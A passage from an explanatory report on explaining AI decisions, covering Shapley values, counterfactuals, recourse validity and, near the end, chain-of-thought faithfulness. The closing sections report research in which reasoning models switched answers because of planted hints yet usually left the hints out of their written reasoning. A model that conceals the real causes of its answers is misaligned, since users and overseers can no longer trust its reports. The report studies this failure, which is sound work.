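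Here n is the number of parts, v is the chance of refusal with a given set of parts, and |A| is the number of parts in the set A. The sum runs over every set A that leaves out part i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in A come before part i. The second bracket is the change in the chance of refusal when part i is added to A.

Three parts can arrive in six orders. For the old page, the changes are:

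- 0.40 when it comes first, in two orders (0.50 − 0.10)
- 0.50 when it follows only the instruction, in one order (0.70 − 0.20)
- 0.70 when it follows only the remark, in one order (0.80 − 0.10)
- 0.70 when it comes last, in two orders (0.90 − 0.20)

These add up to 3.40 over the six orders, so the average is 0.567. The same calculation gives 0.117 each for the instruction and the remark. Before rounding, the three values add up to exactly 0.80, the rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

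Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values have all of three properties. The scores add up to the output, counting from a starting value. A part that is missing from the input scores zero. And if the model changes so that a part contributes more, or the same, in every combination, its score does not fall. LIME does not guarantee the first and third properties, because its designers chose its weights by rule of thumb. The three methods compare as follows:

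| Part | Leave-one-out | Linear fit, as in LIME | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction (S) | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| Old page (P) | 0.70 | 0.575 | 0.567 |
| Remark (M) | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.825 | 0.80 |

All three methods identify the page as the main influence, so the engineers know where to look. None of them shows that the page is outdated or that the refusal is wrong, because every number in the table would be the same if 14 days were still the company's policy.

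The scores also leave out how the page got into the input. The customer's word "cancelled" led the search to the old page, but the engineers kept that page in place when they removed her remark. To measure this effect, they would have to repeat the search for each version of the input.

### From a credit score to a chatbot

Attribution is easiest when a model only adds up points. Lundberg and Lee show that, if the facts are independent, a fact's Shapley value is then its weight multiplied by the difference between this person's figure and the average. Suppose the credit agency subtracts 35 points for each unpaid phone bill, and the average applicant has 0.2 unpaid bills. The router customer has two, so their Shapley value is −35 × (2 − 0.2) = −63. Her unpaid bills lower her score by 70 points compared with having none, and by 63 compared with the average applicant. Both figures are correct,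 so she needs to know which comparison the agency made.

Text has no average value to compare with, so the engineers could delete the old page, replace it with a blank one or replace it with the new policy. With the page deleted, the chance of refusal is 0.20, which gives the old page a leave-one-out score of 0.70. With the new policy in its place, the chance might be 0.02, and the score would be 0.88. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that Lundberg and Lee's proof assumes the model's output for every combination of parts has already been fixed. The proof therefore cannot determine what "absent" should mean.

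The number of versions also grows quickly with the number of parts. Three parts make eight versions, 20 make more than a million, and a chatbot's input can contain thousands of tokens. Engineers therefore test a sample of the versions and estimate the scores from it. A complete list of scores would be little use to a customer anyway. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can understand a prediction from the weights of hundreds or thousands of contributing features.

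Scoring larger units, such as whole pages, reduces the number of versions. It may also be more accurate, since words affect one another's meaning. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs fail even for some very simple functions if the inputs are correlated, while scores for groups of inputs can succeed. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calculates Shapley values for the documents that a chatbot's search retrieves. This is feasible only for a few documents. It also assumes that the documents are independent, which the paper calls unrealistic because documents retrieved for one question tend to overlap.

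Both kinds of score can mislead an engineer when parts of the input repeat the same information. Suppose the search had returned two pages with the 14-day limit, and either one was enough to raise the chance of refusal from 0.20 to 0.90. Leave-one-out would score both pages zero, because removing one leaves the other in place. Their Shapley values would be 0.35 each, which correctly shows that both matter. But an engineer who deleted only one page, expecting the chance of refusal to fall by 0.35, would find it unchanged.

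*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that Shapley values may not add up to the correct total if engineers rerun a language model each time the formula calls for the same version of the input. The formula adds each intermediate result in one place and subtracts it in another, and the two won't cancel out if the runs differ. Storing and reusing one result per version restores the total, but can make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several runs makes the scores steadier, but guarantees the total only if the engineers also store and reuse the averages.

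Naudot and colleagues tested these methods by asking GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to name a disease from a list of symptoms. As the number of symptoms changed, the method that stored results stayed closest to the ordinary Shapley calculation, while leave-one-out fluctuated. The time needed to compute the full Shapley values grew exponentially as the number of symptoms rose from four to ten. Each run takes even more computation with models that generate long reasoning text.

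### When the output is a text

The refund request is easy to score because the chatbot either pays or refuses, and the engineers can count each result. If a customer asks how to restart a router, the chatbot answers with a paragraph, which the engineers must turn into a number before they can score the parts of the input. Naudot and colleagues measure how similar in meaning each new answer is to the original. This method detects a change of subject, but it may count "you can have the refund" and "you cannot have the refund" as similar.

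*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead scores a token in the prompt by how much it raises the probability of the whole response. This is hard to compute because it requires the probability of the response when that token is unknown, and a language model only gives the probability of the next token when all earlier tokens are known. The score also explains only one exact wording of a refusal.

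A third approach gives every token of the answer its own set of scores. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) describes this for models that handle both images and text. The scores can show, for example, that a model used the picture for its first few words and then relied on patterns learned in training. But the approach produces many scores, such as 120 for three inputs and a 40-token answer. According to *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended text.

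### Attention weights

The attention weights in a transformer language model look like ready-made attribution scores. The model uses them to compute weighted sums over tokens, and engineers can display them as highlighting on the input. If the model gave "14 days" a large weight when generating the reply "cannot", the highlighting would seem to explain the refusal.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions on a range of language tasks. They found that the weights often did not correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) gives an example adapted from their work, in which a model attended to the word "garden" in a sentence about where Sandra had travelled. Researchers could shift the weights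 to other words and still get a similar output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately from the rest of the model, although a model's parameters produce its attention weights and its predictions together. The trained model might never produce the altered weights. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) summarises their position as "attention is an explanation, not the explanation".

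The reply shows that attention can carry some information about a model, but this isn't enough for a company to tell a customer that the highlighted words caused the refusal. The company would have to change those words and check the result. A large language model also computes many sets of attention weights in each layer, so a company could choose whichever set looked most convincing. Attribution graphs are meant to trace more of the computation inside the network.

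### Why a score may not predict what happens next

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that when a customer's income has a positive score, concluding that a higher income would have helped can be no better than a guess. A customer who learns of the score will probably draw that conclusion. The theorem covers SHAP and a related method called Integrated Gradients. Both are "complete", meaning that the scores add up to the difference between this output and an average output. They are also "linear", meaning that if a model just adds up separate effects, each input's score depends only on that input's effect.

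Suppose a model's only input is income, and it gives an applicant a 60% chance of approval when the average for all applicants is 50%. The scores must add up to the difference, so her income scores 0.10. Because this score compares her with other applicants, it would be the same whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her chance of approval.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for models with many inputs, one can always construct two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in an input but give that input the same score. Someone who sees only the score can do no better than guess which model they have, because being right more often about one means being wrong more often about the other. This is true even when the score is zero, so a lender could report that an applicant's name scored zero even though a different name would have changed the decision.

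The theorem applies only if the model is flexible enough to bend in different directions, as neural networks are, and the input can take many values. It does not apply to a simple points formula. It also rules out only a general guarantee, so scores might still work for the models that companies train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell if raising an input would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing on both questions. LIME and two methods based on the model's slope could do better on simple tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

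Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. The theorem does not apply directly to the refund request, because its parts are only present or absent, but the advice still applies. If the customer asks what would have happened without the old page, the table of eight versions shows a 20% chance of refusal. Subtracting the page's Shapley value from 0.90 would wrongly give 33%.

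### Different methods, different reasons

In the refund case, leave-one-out ranks the remark above the instruction, while the other two methods rank them equally. Such disagreements are common. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled that bankruptcy had counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against it in another.

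Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods disagreed more about text than about tables of data. In a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods agreed on both the word and its rank for fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. When practitioners were shown conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses they used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

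A newer benchmark, *AGOP-IxG* (2026), also found that no method was best in all conditions. It warns that companies that choose a method by reputation risk giving people who contest a decision "plausible-sounding but inaccurate" explanations.

The same scoring method can also produce different reasons for different models, even when all of them predict accurately. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) generated 10,000 artificial credit scores from a simple formula and trained five models that all predicted them accurately. In the formula, the share of available credit in use mattered slightly more than late payments, but the SHAP values for two of the models reversed that order. SHAP may still have described those models correctly, since they may have learned different weights. But a lender that switched from one accurate model to another could start giving applicants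 different reasons for refusals.

These differences matter in American credit law because it lets creditors choose how to rank the principal reasons for a refusal. Two lenders could run the same model on the same applicant and send her different reasons, each supported by a recognised method. The CFPB's withdrawn circular would have required lenders to check that their method was accurate for their model.

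### Matching the methods to legal duties

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to match methods to legal duties. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on qualities such as faithfulness, stability and brevity, then weighted the ratings according to what they judged each article of the AI Act to require. For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, SHAP scored highest, with 0.80 out of 1. LIME gets 0.40 by the same formula, mainly because its random sampling can give different scores for the same case.

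The ranking is a weak basis for choosing a method. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues revised all of them without making new measurements. They gave SHAP the maximum rating for including every influence on the output and nothing else, which seems to conflict with the finding that a SHAP score of zero does not rule out an influence. They acknowledge that a method's high score does not prove legal compliance.

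Even accurate scores need translating before a customer can use them. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do this in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, using data on 39,239 consumer loans. They trained two credit models, ranked the factors behind individual predictions and gave the rankings to GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When given the rankings, the language models almost always kept the right set of top factors. When they had to work out the rankings themselves, their answers generally matched the credit models' rankings poorly. A few worked examples helped with the simpler credit model, but not consistently with the more complex one.

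Geng and colleagues conclude that language models should describe the scores in words but not replace the methods that calculate them. The description is only as accurate as the scores, and its fluency might hide errors in them.

### Why scores do not show that a decision was wrong

A refused applicant who thinks the lender made a mistake may not want to change anything about herself. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what would entitle her to have the decision reversed. In one of their examples, LIME indicates that requesting a larger loan would increase her chance of approval. This seems absurd, and it may well reveal that the model is wrong somewhere among cases similar to hers, but the refusal in her own case could still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for counterfactual explanations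 and for Anchors, a method that finds a set of facts that are enough to keep the decision the same in nearly all cases.

Most models are wrong about some cases, so a lender could accept the criticism and keep the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would give it a stronger reason to reconsider:

- **Wrong data.** The lender's record contains an error, and the model approves the application once someone corrects it.
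- **Conflicting models.** Other models that the lender had equally good grounds to choose would have approved it.
- **Overruling evidence.** A relevant fact that the model never received would change the conclusion. A student whom software accuses of cheating could produce earlier drafts of the essay.

Disagreement among equally good models does not prove that the applicant should get the loan, but it gives her grounds to ask for a closer look. Suppose seven of ten such models refuse her and three approve her. Three models are wrong if refusal is correct, and seven are wrong if approval is correct. A lender that picked one of the ten at random therefore had at least a 30% chance of picking a model that was wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to all three kinds of evidence.

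The deciding evidence in the refund case also comes from outside the model. The new policy page proves that the refusal was wrong, but the chatbot never received that page, so scoring the old input more precisely would not have uncovered it.

### Models that need no separate explanation

If scores are so unreliable, a company could avoid needing them by using a model that people can understand from the start, such as a short list of rules or a table of points. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that companies and public bodies should do this for such decisions instead of building opaque models and explaining them afterwards. Lundberg and Lee, who designed SHAP for complex models, accept part of this argument when they write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

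People usually object to simple models because, as Krishna and colleagues note, complex models often predict better. A lender that predicts less well refuses more people who would have repaid. The loss of accuracy may be small in credit scoring, since Li reports that simple models remain competitive there and that lenders still use them widely. Rudin's advice is practical for the instalment plan, because the agency could calculate the score from a points table. The customer could then see that her two unpaid bills lowered it by 70 points, without anyone having to estimate their effect.

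Nobody can write such a points table for open conversation, because it needs fixed lists of inputs and outcomes, while customers ask about anything in any words and expect a written answer. But the internet company could move refund decisions into ordinary code, as with the instalment plan, and use the language model only to recognise the request. The model might still misread what the customer wanted, and its other answers would be as hard to explain as before.

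Code can be out of date too. If nobody had updated the program's refund period from 14 days to 30, it would have refused this customer every time instead of nine times out of ten. But anyone who opened the program would have found the number 14 and could have compared it with the current policy.

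## Telling the customer what would change the outcome

A counterfactual explanation tells a refused customer what would have had to be different for the answer to be yes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, imagine a lender telling an applicant that it refused her loan because she earned £30,000 a year and would have approved it if she had earned £45,000. Unlike a Shapley value, a counterfactual explanation states directly what a different input would have produced. Anyone who can run the lender's model on changed data can produce one, because it does not describe how the model works.

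Two of the paper's authors had argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation. The paper proposes that companies give counterfactuals anyway, for approvals as well as refusals, and whether or not a human took part in the decision. The counterfactuals are meant to help the applicant understand the decision, contest it or change her situation. If she really earns £50,000, she learns that the lender has the wrong figure. If she does earn £30,000, she learns whether the pay rise she expects will be enough.

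Telling customers what would change the outcome appeals to companies because it lets them keep their models secret and produce explanations automatically. In Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. Consumer groups complain about the lack of this kind of information. Consumer Reports' *Comment Letter on Treasury RFI on AI in the Financial Sector* (2024) describes the barriers American consumers face in understanding why they were refused. *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring*, a position paper by the German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), notes that people cannot always work out how their credit scores came about.

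### Finding the smallest change

Many different changes could reverse a refusal, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest. Their method solves this problem:

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ is the changed data, f is the model and y′ is the result the applicant wants. The first term is large when the changed data still miss that result. The second is the distance between the real data and the changed data. The software raises the weight λ step by step until x′ produces a result close enough to y′. For the distance, the paper suggests:

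d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over all the facts about the applicant. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of fact k, which is how far people typically are from the middle value. Dividing by it puts euros and years on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to leave most facts unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

The router customer scored 540 and needs 60 more points. Suppose the credit agency subtracts 10 points for every €500 of debt and adds 10 for every year she has had her bank account. She would reach 600 if she owed €3,000 less or had opened the account six years earlier. If the median absolute deviations are €2,000 and five years, dividing each change by its deviation gives distances of 1.5 and 1.2, so the software would tell her about the bank account, which has the smaller distance. It could not compare either change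 with removing her unpaid phone bills, because most applicants have no unpaid bills and the median absolute deviation for bills is therefore zero. The agency would have to choose another scale for them.

Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They used data from which models are known to learn a bias against black students, and looked for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. Race was coded as 0 for white and 1 for black, and at first the software suggested impossible values such as 0.3. When they allowed only 0 and 1 and used the distance formula above, the software changed only the exam score for the three white students, but changed both the exam score and the race for the two black students.

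A counterfactual can therefore reveal discrimination. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not rule out that race affected the result, because it describes only one of the ways to change that result.

### Why a true counterfactual can be bad advice

The agency can truthfully tell the router customer that her score would have been 610 without the two unpaid phone bills. She will probably take this as advice to pay them. But paying an unpaid bill turns it into a bill paid late, and the agency may still subtract points for that.

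Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that changes in data often do not correspond to things people can do. In their example, a model uses an applicant's income and her time in her current job, and the lender tells her that she needs a higher income. If she moves to a better-paid job, her time in the job goes back to zero and the lender may refuse her again. If she stays and waits for a pay rise, her income and her time in the job both increase, so she needs a smaller rise than the lender told her.

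The formula also measures distance by how much people differ, which doesn't show how hard a change would be for them. Barocas and colleagues point out that a year in a job might count the same as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's, so the two lenders could give the same applicant different advice. The same change can also be harder for some people than for others. Someone who wants a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to stay in her old one to qualify for a loan. A lender could tailor its advice by finding out about her health, family and plans, but that would intrude on her privacy.

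Some advice fails because of the model. A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in their job and reject those who have stayed five or more, so an applicant advised to stay longer could stay too long. Lenders also retrain their models regularly, and a new model may reject an application the old one would have approved. Wachter and colleagues suggest companies could promise by contract to give the customer the result she wants if she makes the stated change within a set time. For example, the internet company could promise to approve the instalment plan if she pays both bills within three months. The company would then bear the risk that the score stays below 600.

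Whoever chooses among the possible counterfactuals gains some power over the customer. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that offers loans at several interest rates and tells a refused applicant how to qualify for the loan that earns the lender the most. She may never learn that a different change would have got her a cheaper loan. Because the method is designed to find changes that are easy to make, it may also mention her income and omit something she cannot change, such as her race.

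The principal reasons that American credit law requires lenders to give for a refusal may not tell an applicant what would change the outcome. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing her points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants. The lender then names the factors on which she fell furthest short. She may be unable to change these factors, which makes them less useful as advice but more useful if she suspects unfair treatment.

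A company can reduce the problem by giving several counterfactuals and letting the customer choose, as both papers discuss. However, *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes several types of counterfactual and shows that nearly all current methods generate only one. Companies may also resist, because someone who collects enough counterfactuals can reconstruct the model. Barocas and colleagues want companies to at least disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest considering a legal duty to act in the customer's best interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client.

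### When a correct reason does not help

If a company has several grounds for refusing a customer, an explanation can name a true one without telling the customer what would change the outcome. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tests how often this happens when language models explain decisions based on written rules.

In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. The rules exclude families with net assets above $100,000 and families that own a home suitable for them to live in. This family is excluded on both grounds. The language model Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the correct regulation. If the family reduced its assets to below $100,000 and reapplied, the agency would refuse it again because of the home.

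Arunkumar calls the missing quality "recourse validity". An explanation has this quality if some change to the facts the explanation cites would reverse the decision while the person's request stays the same. Keeping the request the same rules out advice such as telling a student to apply for a different grant.

We can check from the rules whether an explanation gives recourse. We first list every set of facts that is just enough for a refusal. In the housing case there are two sets, one containing only the assets and the other only the home. The explanation gives recourse exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every set. If it misses a set, those facts stay as they are and the refusal stands. Mathematicians call a selection that includes at least one fact from every set a "hitting set".

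An explanation that gives just one complete reason always fails when the sets have no facts in common, but any complete reason works if they all share a changeable fact. In one system Arunkumar tested, which controls access to software projects, every reason involved the user's role, so changing the role could remove all of them.

The test treats each fact as something the person can change separately. But a family that sold its home would have to count the proceeds as assets, which is the kind of connection between facts Barocas and colleagues describe.

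### Testing 141,750 explanations

Arunkumar converted seven sets of rules into programs. Four control access to computer systems, and three decide eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid in the United States. From each set, Arunkumar drew 30 refusals with several reasons and 30 with only one, for a total of 420 cases. Twenty language models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote 141,750 explanations under various instructions. The larger models received only the cases with several reasons.

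Another language model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and a program worked out whether changing those facts could reverse the refusal. Arunkumar checked the lists by labelling 200 explanations by hand. In 95% of cases, the hand labels and the model's lists led to the same conclusion about whether the refusal could be reversed.

When a refusal had several reasons, checking whether an explanation's reasons were correct did not show whether following it would change the outcome. In pairs where only one explanation would change the outcome, the check scored that one higher 49% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance. For refusals with a single reason, the same check scored 93% on the small models' explanations. Among 17,859 explanations that gave at least one reason in full, a person who followed the explanation would still have been refused in 37% of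 cases.

Language models used as judges made the same mistake when asked the wrong question. When three judges were asked whether the reasons were correct, they rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. When they were asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna distinguished useful explanations from useless ones 97% of the time and Gemma-4-31B 92%, but Qwen3.8-27B only 67%. A company that uses a language model as a judge therefore has to choose both the question and the model carefully.

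Stronger models did much better. For refusals with several reasons, the five leading commercial models gave recourse in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% to 70% for the 11 smallest open models. Letting open models reason before they answered also helped. Four of them improved from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%. But results fell in every group as the number of reasons grew:

| Reasons for the refusal | 11 small open models | Four open models with reasoning | Five leading commercial models |
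|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| Three | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| Four or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

Arunkumar then varied the instructions. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the rate for all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The commercial models gained at most five points, since they had little room to improve. Asking what the person should change hardly helped the three small models that received this instruction. They did best when a program worked out all the reasons and put them in the prompt:

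| What the prompt asked for or supplied | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short explanation | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| What the person would have to change | 34% | 25% | 29% |
| Every rule that caused the refusal | 79% | 84% | 55% |
| The smallest sufficient change, worked out by a program | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| Every reason, worked out by a program | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

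An explanation meets the standard of recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites would lead to approval, even if the explanation does not specify the change. This standard is lenient, so Arunkumar also tested the changes that explanations proposed. For the three small models, making the proposed changes led to approval only 17% to 21% of the time.

The experiment does not show how often real applicants have this problem. Most refusals under the food assistance, housing and student aid rules had several reasons, but Arunkumar counted every possible combination of facts equally, and some combinations may be rare among applicants. When a refusal has just one reason, naming it may be enough. Arunkumar cites user studies of such refusals in which short statements of reasons helped people reverse the decision as often as counterfactuals did.

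In the three benefits systems, 45% to 86% of the possible refusals with several reasons were based on facts that an applicant cannot change, such as citizenship. In these cases, an honest explanation would be that nothing the applicant could do would make them eligible. Arunkumar did not test whether the models would give that explanation.

The findings are also relevant to American credit notices. A lender that lists only four reasons, in line with the commentary on Regulation B, could omit a fifth that is enough for a refusal by itself. The applicant would then discover it only when she applied again.

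### Explanations that differ between groups

A company might also give explanations of different quality to two people it refuses for the same reason. For *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), Veldanda wrote 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each had two versions, identical except for details such as a name that suggested the person's gender, race, age or religion. The prompt stated the decision, so the model only had to justify it. Five models produced 400 pairs of explanations.

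The explanations in a pair differed by 30 words on average, and also in tone, reading difficulty and how certain they sounded. Veldanda found all these differences statistically significant, but tested only whether their size was greater than zero, which is true of almost any two texts. Veldanda did not measure how much explanations vary when the name changes but the group stays the same, so the overall figures do not show that models treat groups differently.

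Comparisons that recorded which group got more are better evidence. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men and contained more distinct points. Explanations for Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer points than those for Christians, but that result comes from only eight scenarios. Veldanda found no significant difference in any particular direction for race or age. Longer explanations are not necessarily more useful, and nobody rated the texts for quality.

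The two explanations in a pair differed in length by an average of 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 13 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes gave one person fewer than ten words and the other several paragraphs. Veldanda told the two models with the largest differences either to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone or reading difficulty.

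A company that has a language model write its refusals could therefore send one customer a full list of reasons and another a single sentence, and it would have to compare many letters to notice the difference.

### Computing the reasons and wording them separately

When a decision follows a fixed rule, a company can avoid most of these failures by computing the reasons from the rule and using the language model only to put them into words. Suppose the internet company moves refund decisions into ordinary code that refunds the €60 set-up fee if the customer cancelled within 30 days and has returned the modem.

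The original customer cancelled after 20 days. If she has returned the modem, the program pays her and she needs no explanation. If she still has it, the program refuses and lists the unreturned modem as the only reason. The program can check whether returning the modem would get her paid by running the request again with the modem marked as returned.

Another customer cancelled after 34 days and still has the modem. Each fact is enough for a refusal. A language model that read the policy and mentioned only the modem would send him to the post office for nothing. The program instead finds both reasons and marks the cancellation date as something he cannot change. The chatbot can then write:

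> We cannot refund your set-up fee because you cancelled after 34 days, and our limit is 30. Returning the modem will not change this.

The language model can translate this message or answer questions about it, but it may leave out a reason. Even with every reason in the prompt, 13% of Llama-3.1-8B's explanations failed to give recourse. The company can prevent such omissions by inserting the reasons as fixed text, which would also give every customer the same list. Or it can use software to extract the reasons from each draft and compare them with the program's list before sending the message.

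Even if the program used an outdated limit, the customer would see that limit in the message and could compare it with the published terms.

Customers may struggle to understand a decision even when it is based on a limited set of criteria. SCHUFA now calculates its credit score from twelve criteria and shows customers the same score that banks see. But vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) reports complaints about how transparent and understandable the new score is.

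### Questions that no rule decides

For many questions that customers ask a chatbot, no rule determines the answer. Suppose a customer asks which of five internet contracts would suit her, and the chatbot recommends the most expensive. No program can list the facts that were enough for this recommendation, because the language model produced it itself. The company could repeat the request with and without the sentence "I work from home" and see how often the recommendation changed. This would show how the sentence affects the recommendation, but the company would have no rule for checking whether the recommendation was right.

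When a language model decides, the smallest change to the input that alters its answer may also be meaningless to the customer. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this problem with images. The method that finds counterfactuals can also find changes to a picture that people can barely see but that make a model label it as something else. A camera would be unlikely to produce the altered picture. Wachter and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals will not be reliable explanations for such complex data until researchers can better describe which changes are realistic.

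Text has a similar problem. In the original refund case, a search for the smallest change to the input might well find the lucky wording "I changed my mind" before it found the new policy page, because it takes only a few different words. But the customer did nothing wrong by writing "cancelled", and telling her about the other wording would only give her a phrase that happens to work. It would be more useful to the company's engineers, who could learn that the chatbot's page search depends too heavily on titles.

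Wachter and colleagues' definition also assumes that the same input always gives the same result. For a chatbot whose answers vary, a counterfactual can give only the probability that the answer would have been different.

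## The model's own account of why it answered

A customer who asks a chatbot why it refused them will usually get a fluent reason, which researchers call a self-explanation. The model generates it after the refusal, so it cannot have caused the refusal. Many models also generate reasoning text before they answer, and this text can be one of the causes of the answer. Engineers who can see the reasoning text may take it for a transcript of the decision, but neither it nor a self-explanation is a record of the computation that led to the answer.

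### Asking the chatbot afterwards

Suppose the customer in the refund case asks, "Why can't I have the money back?" The software adds her question to the conversation and runs the model again. The model generates its reply from the text of the conversation, which now includes its refusal. It has no log of the earlier run to look up, and it has been fine-tuned to write what people find reasonable.

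The model's account may still be right. If the old policy page were still in the input, the chatbot would probably reply that the refund period is 14 days and that the customer cancelled after 20. But if the software had removed the page to save space, the model would have to generate a reason from what was left, and might write that set-up fees are never refundable. The customer could not tell which reply was closer to the cause of the original answer.

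In the one run in ten that ends with a refund, the chatbot would answer the same question with a reason for paying, even though the input is identical. Neither that explanation nor the one for refusing would be likely to mention chance, which people seldom give as a reason for a decision.

Self-explanations can also be wrong about simple tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a model described adding two numbers by the method taught in school, but researchers who traced its computation found that it had also used a shortcut.

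### Why reasoning text is not a transcript

Reasoning text is better evidence of why a model gave an answer, because the model uses that text as input when it generates the answer. For the refund request, the reasoning might read, "The page allows 14 days. The customer cancelled after 20. No exceptions. Refuse politely." If it had contained "30 days" instead of "14 days", the model might well have approved the refund.

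However, the policy page and the customer's message are still in the input too, and they can affect the answer directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this a shortcut that bypasses the reasoning text, and sets three conditions for faithful reasoning text:

- **Sufficiency:** the text determines the answer.
- **Completeness:** once someone has the text, the prompt tells them little more about the answer.
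- **Necessity:** the model uses the text to reach the answer.

The last condition is the hardest to check, because reasoning text can predict an answer perfectly without affecting it if the prompt causes the model to produce both.

Barez and colleagues give two reasons why a model's text and its computation diverge. First, a transformer does many things in parallel, while text presents one step after another. When asked to divide 24 by 3, a model may simultaneously recall the result, recognise the multiplication table for 8 and carry out a division, then write down only the division. Second, a model can have several ways to reach the same answer, so blocking one doesn't change the answer. In one of their examples, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a text about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12. Much of the evidence for both points comes from smaller models.

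Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, goes further, arguing that reasoning mainly takes place in a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output. In some experiments, researchers could predict from these numbers whether an answer would be correct before the written reasoning reached it. Wang proposes this as a default assumption, with exceptions such as systems built so that the answer has to depend on the written steps.

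### Planting a cause and looking for it in the text

Normally nobody knows the true cause of an answer, so nobody can check whether the reasoning text contains it. Researchers get around this by planting a cause themselves. The experiment usually runs as follows:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
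3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is the number of cases in which the text acknowledges the hint, divided by the number in which the hint changed the answer. Step 3 matters because a hint that had no effect does not need to be mentioned.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. One of their methods, according to Barez and colleagues, was to reorder the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern but contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

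These models lacked the training in long reasoning that many models now receive. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested two models that had it, adding six types of hint to questions from two standard tests of knowledge. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The models' written reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint, so a company should not assume that a long explanation is complete. When training rewarded the use of hints, models came to rely on them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

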